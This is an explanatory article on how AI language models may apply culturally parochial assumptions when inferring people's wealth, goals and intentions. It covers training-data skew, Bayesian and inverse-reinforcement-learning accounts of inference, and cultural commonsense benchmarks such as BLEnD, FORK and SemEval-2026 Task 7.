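# Culturally parochial priors in AI inferences about people's circumstances and intentions

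## How the same behaviour supports different conclusions in different societies

AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often have to infer things they have not been told, such as how much money a user has, why a neighbour behaved oddly, or whether the writer of a message is upset. They infer these things from what people do and say, but the same behaviour can mean different things in different societies. A model that learned mostly from American and other Western text may interpret everyone's behaviour by the conventions of that text. A culturally parochial prior is an assumption that fits one society but that a model applies to people from others without flagging it.

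In *Be Careful Where You Smile*, Krys, Vauclair and colleagues (2015) asked students in 44 cultures to rate eight photographed faces, four smiling and four not, for intelligence and honesty. Half the students saw a given person smiling, and the other half saw the same person with a neutral face. Students rated the smiling faces as more intelligent in 18 cultures and less intelligent in six, while smiling made no significant difference in the other 20. German students rated the smilers' intelligence about one standard deviation higher, while Japanese students rated it 0.41 standard deviations lower. But the Japanese students also rated the smilers 0.47 standard deviations higher for honesty, so smiling did not simply make a worse impression in Japan. This fits a later review, *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, in which impressions of competence seem to vary more between cultures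 than impressions of good intentions do.

Krys and colleagues measured only impressions, not whether the smiling people were in fact cleverer. Still, an observer who had learned from German students what a smile conveys would get even the direction of the effect wrong for Japanese students. Most earlier research on smiling could not have revealed this, because psychologists had done most of it in societies that Joseph Henrich and colleagues labelled WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). These populations are the most studied in psychology and also the most present in the text that AI models learn from.

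### The wink and the twitch

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had a simpler example, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. In Geertz's retelling in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one in an involuntary twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. Ryle adds a third boy, who mocks the second by winking badly on purpose, and Geertz imagines this boy practising at home in front of a mirror, where the same movement is a rehearsal.

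Ryle argued that winking is a single act, which consists of contracting an eyelid on purpose where a public code makes that a secret signal. An observer who doesn't know the code therefore fails to identify the act, however clearly they see the movement. Ryle called a report of the movement alone a thin description, and a report that includes what it meant to the people involved a thick description. Geertz considered thick description the task of anthropology.

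Geertz's own example, which has higher stakes, concerns a Jewish merchant named Cohen in the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Robbers from a rebel Berber tribe took Cohen's goods and killed two visitors. Local custom entitled him to an indemnity of four or five times what he had lost, so he went into the hills with armed men and the sheikh with whom he had a trade pact, and they seized the tribe's flocks. After long talks the two sides settled on 500 sheep. The Berbers on both sides understood what was going on. The French soldiers who saw Cohen come back with the animals did not believe his explanation. They took him for a spy, put him in prison and kept the sheep. They had all the visible facts and his own account, but they were not familiar with a society in which a man might walk out of rebel country with 500 sheep because somebody owed them to him.

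In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) uses Geertz's fieldwork on Balinese cockfights, where a man might stake a large part of a year's income at even odds on a bird that was plainly outmatched. This would be foolish if the aim were money, but the bets were about allegiance and saving face. Schmer-Galunder argues that AI systems trained on surface signals miss this kind of meaning. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, are more hopeful about language models. A thumbs-up, in their example, signals approval in Western countries and contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa. Older systems could register only counts, such as clicks and shares, which leave out the context needed to tell the two meanings apart. Language models work with words, which can carry that context.

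That argument seems right but incomplete. A language model was trained on many people's own explanations of what they were doing and why, so it has more to go on than the French garrison did. But how well it can interpret behaviour in a particular society depends partly on whose explanations they were.

### Where a model's assumptions come from

A prior is what a model assumes about a person before it sees any evidence about them. A language model learns these assumptions first from pretraining on large collections of documents, and then from post-training, when developers use example answers and human ratings to shape its responses.

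Much of this text is American. English is the content language of 49.5% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Its share is higher still in the training mixtures that developers have documented, at roughly 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, both old models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, and reports that 51.3% of 175,000 randomly chosen addresses led to servers in the United States. India, with its tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) repeated the analysis on five collections and found that most pages were in the United States, and most of the rest in other English-speaking countries. The mix of sources makes C4 more American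 still, as it is heavy with Wikipedia articles, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

A server's location is a rough guide to where a writer is, since many websites are hosted abroad. Spelling and vocabulary are another measure. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted how often the forms in 1,813 matched American and British pairs appeared in six pretraining collections and 21 post-training datasets. American forms were more common in every one. They made up 76% of the matches in the post-training datasets, and 87% in the group of those datasets that covers human preferences about safe answers.

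None of these counts measures conventions directly. A writer in Manila may well use American spelling, and American text contains plenty of reporting on other countries. The counts make an American default plausible, but the audits that ask models questions without naming a country are a better test of whether it exists.

### The inference as a formula

Probability theory gives a way to write down what a careful observer should do. Suppose that a user mentions a behaviour *h* and the model wants to know whether some circumstance *w* holds, such as being wealthy. The conversation also contains cultural cues *c*, meaning anything that is evidence of where the user comes from, such as a shop name or the format of a phone number. Let *b* stand for the user's background, the society or community whose conventions give the behaviour its meaning. Then:

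P(w | h, c) = Σ_b P(w | h, b) × P(b | h, c)

In words, the model works out what the behaviour would imply within each possible background, and then averages the answers, giving each background a weight equal to its probability. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies both parts:

P(w | h, b) = P(h | w, b) × P(w | b) / P(h | b)

P(b | h, c) is proportional to P(b) × P(c | b) × P(h | b)

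The likelihood P(h | w, b) is the probability of the behaviour among people of background b who are in circumstance w. The base rate P(w | b) is here the share of people of that background who are wealthy, and P(b) is the weight the model gives to a background before it has read anything. The last line includes the behaviour as well as the cues, because a behaviour that is common in one society and rare in another is evidence of where the person lives.

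The formula assumes that once a person's background is known, the cues give no further information about their wealth or the behaviour. This is a simplification. For example, the name of an expensive shop is evidence of both a person's city and their wealth.

Suppose a user mentions a live-in housekeeper. In two hypothetical societies, A and B, 10% of people are wealthy. In A, 30% of the wealthy and 0.5% of everyone else have a live-in housekeeper. In B, the shares are 90% and 25%. All these numbers are invented.

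| Out of 10,000 people (invented numbers) | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wealthy, with a live-in housekeeper | 300 | 900 |
| Not wealthy, with a live-in housekeeper | 45 | 2,250 |
| Everyone with a live-in housekeeper | 345 | 3,150 |
| Chance that a person with a housekeeper is wealthy | 87% | 29% |

Having a housekeeper is some evidence of wealth in both societies. But the wealthy are 60 times as likely as other people to have one in A and only 3.6 times as likely in B, so most people with a housekeeper in B are not wealthy.

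Suppose next that the model does not know where the user lives and starts with 90% of its weight on A. Live-in housekeepers are about nine times as common in B as in A (3,150 against 345), which almost exactly cancels the nine-to-one head start. After the mention, the two societies are about equally probable, and the correct answer is 58%, roughly halfway between 87% and 29%. A model that forgot this step and kept its weights at 90 and 10 would say 81%. (The calculation also supposes that people who have housekeepers are equally ready to mention them in both societies, which need not be true.)

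One more cue can remove most of the remaining doubt. If the user also gives a phone number in a format 20 times as common in B, the weight on B rises to about 95% and the chance that the user is wealthy falls to 31%.

Starting with a 90% probability that a user lives in A is correct if nine in ten of the model's users do live there. This prior becomes parochial when it reflects how much of the training text came from A and the model's current users live elsewhere.

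A wrong guess about wealth can change the help a person gets. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied how models adjust their answers to the kind of person they take the user to be. The models rarely mentioned a user's social status outright, but Llama, Meta's model, tended to suggest "high-end options" to users of high status and "budget-friendly" ones to users of low status. A middling household in B could be offered high-end options because it employs a housekeeper.

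### What counts as a background

The example has two distinct societies, but real people do not divide so clearly. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed more than 90 papers on culture and language models and found none that explicitly defined culture. The papers usually used geographical region or language as a proxy, and region often meant country. Grouping people by country is practical because surveys and population figures are organised that way. But it is coarse because everyone belongs to several communities at once, including those of religion, class and profession, and any of them may supply the relevant convention.

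Judgements of the same behaviour can also differ within a country. In the smile study, Krys and colleagues collected two samples in India. In Karnataka, a smile made almost no difference to how intelligent a face looked (a drop of 0.03 standard deviations), while in neighbouring Kerala it lowered the rating by 0.41, as much as in Japan. Each sample had only about a hundred students, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a single figure for India would have described neither group. Similarly, whether a live-in housekeeper is ordinary may depend on city and generation as much as on nationality.

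### Three errors that can look the same

Suppose a user who lives in B mentions a housekeeper, and the model treats the user as almost certainly wealthy. The formula shows three separate reasons this can happen.

The model may assume the wrong background. It then puts nearly all its weight on A and arrives at 87%, which would be a good answer for someone with that background. It may know a great deal about B, but it doesn't use that knowledge.

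Or the model may have the right information about where the user lives but inaccurate estimates for that country. If its estimates for B are too close to the figures for A, with housekeepers in 60% of wealthy homes and 5% of the rest, it will put the probability that the user is wealthy at 57%, about double the correct figure. Telling the model the country again would not correct this. A wrong base rate causes a similar error. If only 3% of people in B were wealthy, the correct answer would be 10%, but a model that used A's 10% base rate would still give 29%.

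The remaining possibility is that the model has the background information but does not use it. If asked directly, it would answer that the user probably lives in B and that housekeepers are common there, but its advice still suits a rich person in A. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that after a single cultural cue, models could identify a user's background about 80% of the time, but the rate at which they answered with the right local units rose much more slowly.

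After a bad answer, asking the model where the user probably lives and how common live-in housekeepers are there would usually show which error produced it. If the model gets the first question wrong, it has assumed the wrong background. If it gets only the second wrong, its information about that background is wrong. If it gets both right, it had the relevant information but didn't use it. Asking users where they live would help with the first error but do little for the second, which requires better information about the society.

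The evidence in the following sections concerns different errors. Question benchmarks and comparisons with surveys generally name the country, so they mostly test the model's information about that country. Prompts that omit the country show which background a model assumes, and studies of models' internal workings can show whether a model contains relevant knowledge that it doesn't use. Experiments on motives and distress are harder to classify, because any of the three errors could cause a misreading. In these experiments, behaviour can also leave a person's goals unclear even to an observer who knows the local conventions well, whereas the wealth in the housekeeper example could in principle be looked up.

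## What behaviour alone can reveal about goals

Goals are harder to check than wealth because nobody can observe them directly. Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do. The "reward" is a function that assigns a number to how much the person wants each action in each situation.

Inferring goals from behaviour can work well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But Rawat and Rust also note that economists and computer scientists independently ran into the problem that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

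### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how deep this difficulty goes. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function. The planner p is everything that leads from wanting to doing, including skill, habits and biases. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

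p(R) = π

The observer can see at most π and wants to know R.

Suppose a host offers a guest food twice, and the guest declines the first time and accepts the second. At least five pairs produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | What the guest wants |
|---|---|---|
| Declines any first offer out of politeness, then follows the reward | +1 for accepting, −1 for declining | To eat |
| Follows the reward at first, then gives in to any repeated offer | −1 for accepting, +1 for declining | Not to eat |
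| Always takes the action with the highest reward | +1 for exactly what the guest did, 0 for anything else | To decline once and then accept |
| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for exactly what the guest did, 0 for anything else | To do anything but that |
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |

The polite guest and the pliant guest are both believable, but they want opposite things. The other three are odd. They include a perfectly rational person and one who does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct all three for any behaviour.

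Even if a host knew everything a guest would do in every situation, including alone in a kitchen, that behaviour by itself would not rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward it receives. If the observer knew that the person was fully rational, watching them in enough different environments would remove most of the ambiguity. The ambiguity remains because the observer does not know how rational the person is, or in what way they fall short.

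Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants Bob's money and thinks he is unlikely to hold those two cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he does hold them. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible under either.

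### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A sensible account of a real person would be long, because it would have to specify every bias and its size, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the same number has less effect for wine. The odd pairs need only a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. A sensible pair can also be turned into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. This adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the reverse.

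Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reasonable programming language, the odd pairs are among the simplest and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. They only conjecture, from informal arguments, that the sensible pair is more complex than the odd ones. One objection is that human behaviour is very complex, so a long, sensible account might be the shortest program that generates it. Even if that is right, the reversed pair would still be about as simple as the sensible one.

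In the discussion under Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader argued that a few obvious tests would be enough. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich evidently does not want to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that ruling out any one absurd reward is easy, but very many would remain. Absurd rewards are probably not the main worry for an AI assistant, because a model trained on human writing is unlikely to conclude that a dinner guest wants nothing at all. It is more likely to confuse a guest who is being polite with one who gives in easily. No general rule about simplicity or sanity separates the two, though a host who knows the local manners can often tell.

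### Assumptions that observation does not supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer goals from behaviour, an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot provide these. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

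In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example of assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Most people would never think to write this down. Gorman and Armstrong consider a full list of such assumptions too complex to write by hand. They also point out that programmers may build some in without noticing, when they choose labels for data that seem obvious to them. Language models probably acquire many of their assumptions in a similar way, from writers and raters who did not think of them as assumptions.

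The blog post *Normative assumptions* describes a shopper whose offer changes for one of three reasons: they have just heard a random number, the seller has insulted or complimented them in private, or the seller has done so in public. The post classes the response to the random number as a bias, the response to public treatment as perfectly rational, and the response to private treatment as somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same each time, so the classification depends on what the observer thinks is worth caring about. The post adds that different cultures would make such judgements very differently.

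Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviours. They infer that any division of a person's behaviour into wants and mistakes reveals something about the cultural background of whoever made the division. A parochial prior can enter a judgement about goals in this way.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices between pairs of options cannot separate how much people want something from how much attention they paid and what they choose by default. Any candidate reward fits the choices if one adjusts the defaults to match. A Bayesian prior does not solve this by itself. When two explanations predict the data equally well, the data do not change their relative probabilities, so a parochial preference for one explanation persists after any number of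 observations.

Better assumptions about how people choose help an observer infer their goals. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people want a robot to reach the same place, but one wrongly believes that the robot can move through walls. They make different choices, yet a method that models how beliefs affect choices recovers their shared goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that how much an observer can learn also depends on what it assumes about the person. If it assumes only that the person's choices improve over time, it can learn their favourite action in each situation but nothing general beyond that. Stronger assumptions allow it to estimate the whole reward function.

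### Which assumptions people share

Nobody has a complete list of the assumptions that all people share, but researchers have tested some candidates. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, participants judged unusual and repetitive movements more likely to be attempts to communicate. The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, had the same intuitions. This suggests that the ability to recognise a movement as a signal may be widespread, even if the signal's meaning depends on a local code, as with the wink.

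People's readings of anger also seem to be partly shared across cultures. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, people in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States all rated angry faces as angrier than sad or neutral ones, but Germans and Israelis rated the anger as more intense than Greeks and Americans did. People in all four countries would probably recognise Gorman and Armstrong's red-faced person as angry, but they might disagree about how angry. The evidence from societies less connected to world media is weaker. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports only mixed support from earlier studies of small-scale societies for the idea that emotional expressions are universal.

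People also differ in how much they think motives matter. Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that people in every society studied so far give more weight to the reasons for an action in some situations than in others, and that some of these patterns are common across societies. According to *Understanding others' preferences*, people in some Pacific societies consider it inappropriate to speculate about what others think or feel.

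These studies suggest that people widely share the assumptions they use to recognise a broad state, such as being angry or trying to communicate. Assumptions about how strong the state is, what it is about and whether anyone should remark on it seem to vary more between cultures. An assistant usually needs to know those details too.

### Options that only the observer sees

To learn anything from a choice, an observer has to know what else the person could have done. Assumptions about those options are local and easy to overlook. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the observer is wrong about those options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging kept them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets concludes that they like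 flashy packaging and paying more.

Freedman and colleagues use the standard model of a noisily rational person, who usually but not always picks the better option:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β × r_θ(c)) / Σ_c′ exp(β × r_θ(c′))

Here C is the set of options the person really has, and the sum runs over every option c′ in it. θ is a hypothesis about what the person wants, r_θ(c) is the reward of option c under that hypothesis, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, they choose at random. If the observer includes an option the person does not have, the sum gains a term, which changes what the observer infers from the person's choice.

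Suppose a woman keeps her savings in cash because no bank is within reach. Her only alternative is to lend the money to a cousin. An observer considers two hypotheses and initially gives the second a 10% probability. The numbers are invented, and β is 1.

| Reward of each option | Cash at home | Loan to cousin | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is an ordinary saver | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| She distrusts banks or is hiding money | 1 | 0 | −1 |

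If the observer knows there is no bank, the choice of cash has a probability of 73% under both hypotheses and so reveals nothing about her attitude to banks. If the observer wrongly supposes that she could use a bank, cash has a probability of 11% for an ordinary saver and 67% for someone with distrust or something to hide. Her choice now looks like strong evidence of distrust or concealment. If she makes the same choice every month, and the observer treats each month as a new decision, the error grows:

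| What the observer believes about the bank | Probability of distrust or concealment after one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly out of reach (true) | 10% | 10% |
| Certainly within reach | 39% | 96% |
| Equally likely to be within reach or not | 16% | 16% |

An observer who is confident that there is a bank becomes more wrong with more observation, while one who allows that there may be no bank stays close to the right answer. The calculation for the second observer assumes that access to a bank is independent of attitudes to banks. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) warns that this kind of independence often fails, for example when people look through options one at a time.

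Nothing alerts the observer to this mistake. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can detect an error in its list of a person's options when the person chooses something that isn't on it, and can then fall back on cautious behaviour. Choosing cash doesn't reveal the error, because every observer's list already includes cash.

Simulations tested five kinds of error in a robot's list of options. The robot watched a simulated person find a route across a grid, then inferred what the person wanted. Regret is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the correct list. Negative regret means the error happened to help.

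| Options the observer assumes, compared with the real ones | Who has the best option on their list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Both | 0.04 |
| Imaginary options added | Both | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Both | −0.001 |
| Imaginary options added | Only the observer | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some added | Only the observer | 2.059 |

By far the most harmful error occurred when the observer left out some of the person's real options and the best option on the observer's list was one the person didn't have. The person's choice can then be the worst on that list, and the observer may conclude that they want the opposite of what they actually want. The savings example fits this description if the observer also overlooks the cousin. Cash is then the worse of the two options on the observer's list, and the observer's estimated probability of distrust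 or concealment rises to 45% after one month instead of 39%.

Median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the options did not change what the robot did. The average was high because of a few cases with very large regret, up to 24.7. There were only 24 simulated cases of each kind, and Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the lists of options at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

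They suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. This makes sense for avoiding the worst kind of error, but it would not help the woman with the cash much, because the observer has wrongly included a bank among her options. Their other suggestion, that the robot should check the list of options with the person, suits her better.

### When a prior is confidently wrong

An assistant that isn't sure what a user wants can keep several goals in mind and revise their probabilities as it learns more. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that does this. In simplified form, for a goal g, actions a and words u:

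P(g | a, u) is proportional to P(g) × P(a | g) × P(u | g)

The assistant then chooses the action with the best average outcome across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If two likely goals lie behind the same locked door, it makes sense to unlock the door before knowing which goal is right.

How quickly such an assistant corrects itself depends on the prior, P(g). Suppose each observation is three times as probable under the user's true goal as under the alternatives. If the true goal starts with a probability of one in four, it reaches 90% after three observations. If it starts at one in a thousand, it takes seven observations to become more likely than not, and if it starts at one in a million, it takes 13. If it starts at zero, it stays there, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A user who asks one question and leaves may provide only one or two useful observations.

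This arithmetic is also optimistic because it assumes the assistant interprets each observation correctly. If the assistant thinks a behaviour is equally likely under two goals, observing the behaviour does not change its probabilities, even when local people would take it as evidence for one of the goals. In the savings example, the probabilities moved in the wrong direction.

Practical systems can also lose the true goal even if its starting probability was above zero. The program in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tracks a limited number of guesses and regularly discards the unlikely ones. Later evidence cannot raise the probability of a discarded guess, so the program has a separate step that proposes discarded goals again. A language model does not normally keep an explicit list of goals with probabilities,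 so the formula is better understood as a standard for judging its answers than as a description of how it works.

### What users say and what they leave out

A strong objection is that users can tell an assistant what they want. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce the same record of a person's past but call for different actions. Any method that relies only on the record, however long it is, will be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds. A direct and reliable statement from the person can resolve the ambiguity. Assistants receive such statements constantly, which puts them in a much better position than a robot that can only watch.

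But the statement has to be reliable, and judging its reliability requires another assumption about people. The dinner guest's first refusal was presumably a statement too, and a host who took "no, thank you" literally would have failed to feed a guest who wanted food but refused out of politeness.

Requests are also incomplete. In one task from Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives without saying how many. The assistant has to work out the number from the plates and the convention that each diner gets one of each. People leave out what they expect the listener to know, and much of that is local knowledge. A woman who asks where to keep her savings may not mention that there is no bank nearby, because everyone she usually talks to knows it. An assistant could ask her, or its developers could train it on the judgements of people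 from many societies, though each remedy has drawbacks.

There may not always be a fixed goal to discover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that a reward function can represent what people value, partly because people construct some of their preferences as they go. The guest may not have known whether they wanted to eat until the host asked again.

This theory cannot show how often real models make these mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour never rules out a wrong interpretation, but not that wrong interpretations are common. Language models have probably picked up many of the assumptions that an observer needs under this theory. Only tests of the models can measure how often they apply the right ones to a person from a particular society.

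## Question benchmarks of cultural commonsense

Cultural commonsense is everyday knowledge that people in one society take for granted and people in another may not share, such as what schoolchildren eat for lunch or whether to leave a tip. Researchers usually test models on it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Most of these questions name a country, so in the housekeeper example they could test whether a model knows that live-in housekeepers are common in B.

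### How researchers build the tests

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, had local people write the questions and supply the answers. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions proposed questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that applied to only one country, leaving 500 that they could ask everywhere. Five people from each place then answered each question, giving up to three short answers each. Reviewers discarded nonsensical answers and grouped different wordings of the same one. Here is one question with its South Korean answers:

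| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | What is a common school cafeteria food in your country? |
| Version for models | The same question with "South Korea" in place of "your country", in Korean or in English |
| Answers from South Koreans | Kimchi (4 votes), rice (3 votes) |
| People who did not know or thought the question did not apply | None |
| Correct as a short answer | Kimchi or rice |
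| Correct in multiple choice | Kimchi, because it has the most votes |

On average, only 3.16 of the five people gave the most common answer to a question, so the answers describe what is usual in a place, though many people there do something else.

The question format affects the score a great deal. In the short-answer version, a model has to produce an answer, and it gets credit for any answer that a local respondent gave. In the multiple-choice version, the three wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question, so a model can answer a question about Korea by recognising which of four foods sounds Korean. Myung and colleagues also excluded questions without a typical answer from this version, which made it easier still.

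In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to more places and ran it as a competition. On their questions about Morocco, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose the right option 85% of the time. When it had to answer similar questions in English in its own words, it was right only 43% of the time.

Researchers also have to decide whether to translate existing questions or write new ones in each place. Translation makes scores easier to compare across languages, but the questions keep the assumptions of the society they came from. Singh and colleagues (2025) developed Global MMLU, a translation into 42 languages of MMLU, a popular exam-style test written in English. They found that models' rankings changed when they counted only the questions that required cultural knowledge. A high rank on the whole exam is therefore a poor guide to how well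 a model knows other societies.

New questions from each place avoid this problem, but they may be harder in one country than in another. Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the advantages of both methods in *Macaron*. They wrote 100 templates with gaps, such as one about how many of four gifts would suit a wedding, and native speakers in 20 countries filled in the gaps. The wrong options had to be plausible within the same country, so that a model could not rule them out as foreign. To check the questions, three other native speakers answered each one, and on average all three chose the same option 91% of the time.

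### Early tests

*FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) has 184 questions about eating customs, based on web searches, blogs and travel guides. Each question has two answers, one that fits the United States and one that fits another country, most often China, Japan or India. One question asks when people drink soup during a meal. The American answer is before the main dish, and the Chinese answer is after it. The first of the question's three versions gives no hint of place, the second mentions Cantonese seafood soup, and the third names China or the United States.

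The seven models tested were of a type that came before chatbots. When the question gave no hint of place, the large version of one model, RoBERTa, chose the American answer to 28 of 31 questions. That shows a default but is not really an error, because these questions have no single right answer. Its mistakes on questions that named a country are harder to excuse. It got all 13 questions about the United States right, but only 16 of the 70 about other countries, where guessing would have given about 35. In the other 54 cases, it chose the American answer.

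The best of the seven models got only 64% of these 70 questions right. Palta and Rudinger asked pairs of people from the United States, China and India to check the questions. The two Indians agreed on only 76% of the questions they checked. They differed over tipping, which varies across India.

A year later, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, tested eight models, including GPT-4, on five countries. A typical question was which side of a car the driver sits on in China. Guessing would have given about 25%. In English, GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of the questions about China, 81% for both the United States and India, 53% for Kenya and 44% for Iran. It did at least as well on China and India as on the United States, so the gap was not simply between the West and everyone else. Shen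 and colleagues think the models did worse on Iran and Kenya because less of their training text covered those countries.

They also asked the questions in each country's main language. In most cases this did not help, even though text in Hindi, for example, is more likely than text in English to describe Indian life. GPT-3.5 answered 79% of the questions about India correctly in English but only 59% in Hindi. GPT-4 did slightly better on China in Chinese and on Iran in Farsi than in English, so the effect depended on the model and the language.

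Shen and colleagues also tested general commonsense, meaning facts that hold everywhere, such as that lemons are sour. They added a country to such statements and asked models whether the statements were true, and they asked models to name the culture in which one holds. Models were worse at confirming a general fact when the prompt mentioned a particular culture, and they tended to attribute general facts to a few dominant cultures. This points to a different misreading from the one in FORK. A model that links ordinary life mainly with a few countries may treat people elsewhere as unusual even where they are not.

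### The figures for the United States and Ethiopia

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the capabilities and risks of AI, cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. These numbers match the BLEnD results of June 2024 (79.22% and 12.18%). They are averages over 16 models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, that are now several generations old.

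The two figures also differ in language, because Myung and colleagues asked about the United States in English and about Ethiopia in Amharic. When they asked about Ethiopia in English, GPT-4 got 46% right and most of the other models got between 34% and 45%. A large part of the drop from 79% to 12% therefore came from the switch to Amharic. The remaining gap is still big, and countries that share a language also show a gap. GPT-4 scored about 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea when asked about both in Korean.

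Myung and colleagues had people examine samples of GPT-4's wrong answers, and few of the errors they describe look like the model defaulting to American culture. Most of the wrong answers about North Korea reflected a South Korean point of view, and many of those about Azerbaijan fitted other countries in the Caucasus. The reviewers judged 48% of the wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypes. For West Java, in Indonesia, the model frequently answered questions about food with *seblak*, one of the region's best-known dishes. When a model lacks information about a place, it seems to answer with whatever it associates most closely with that place, such as a better-documented neighbour or a famous dish.

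More recent scores come from the 2026 competition, where Ousidhoum and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with simple instructions and no outside help. The places below are a selection:

| Place and local language | Correct short answers when asked in English | When asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | – |
| China (Mandarin) | 69% | 74% |
| France (French) | 67% | 79% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 60% | 41% |
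| Japan (Japanese) | 54% | 66% |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 47% | 39% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 43% | 31% |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 42% | 35% |

The figure for Ethiopia in Amharic is nearly three times the 2024 average, though that average included some very weak models. In English, GPT-4.1 scored 42% on Ethiopia, compared with 46% for GPT-4 two years earlier. The two studies prompted the models differently, so this small drop does not mean that models got worse, but these results show no sign of the gap closing.

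High scores from other entries in the competition may not mean that the gap has closed. One team's system, which looked up local information and passed it to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, scored 98% on Ethiopia in both languages and 100% on China. But those questions and answers had been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some newer models had trained on the published benchmark. If so, the 98% is very weak evidence of how well the system knows Ethiopia. On questions that the organisers had newly collected, the same system averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 on its own, and its best result was 82%, for Singapore. The 59.5% is a better guide to its knowledge of everyday life, although it comes from a different set of countries and from a model that is no longer among the strongest.

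### Missing knowledge or weak language skills

A low score in Amharic could mean that a model knows little about Ethiopia or that it is bad at Amharic. Macaron helps separate these explanations because every question is in both English and the local language, with the same content and options. A model that gets a question right in English but wrong in Zulu evidently has the knowledge but cannot use it in Zulu.

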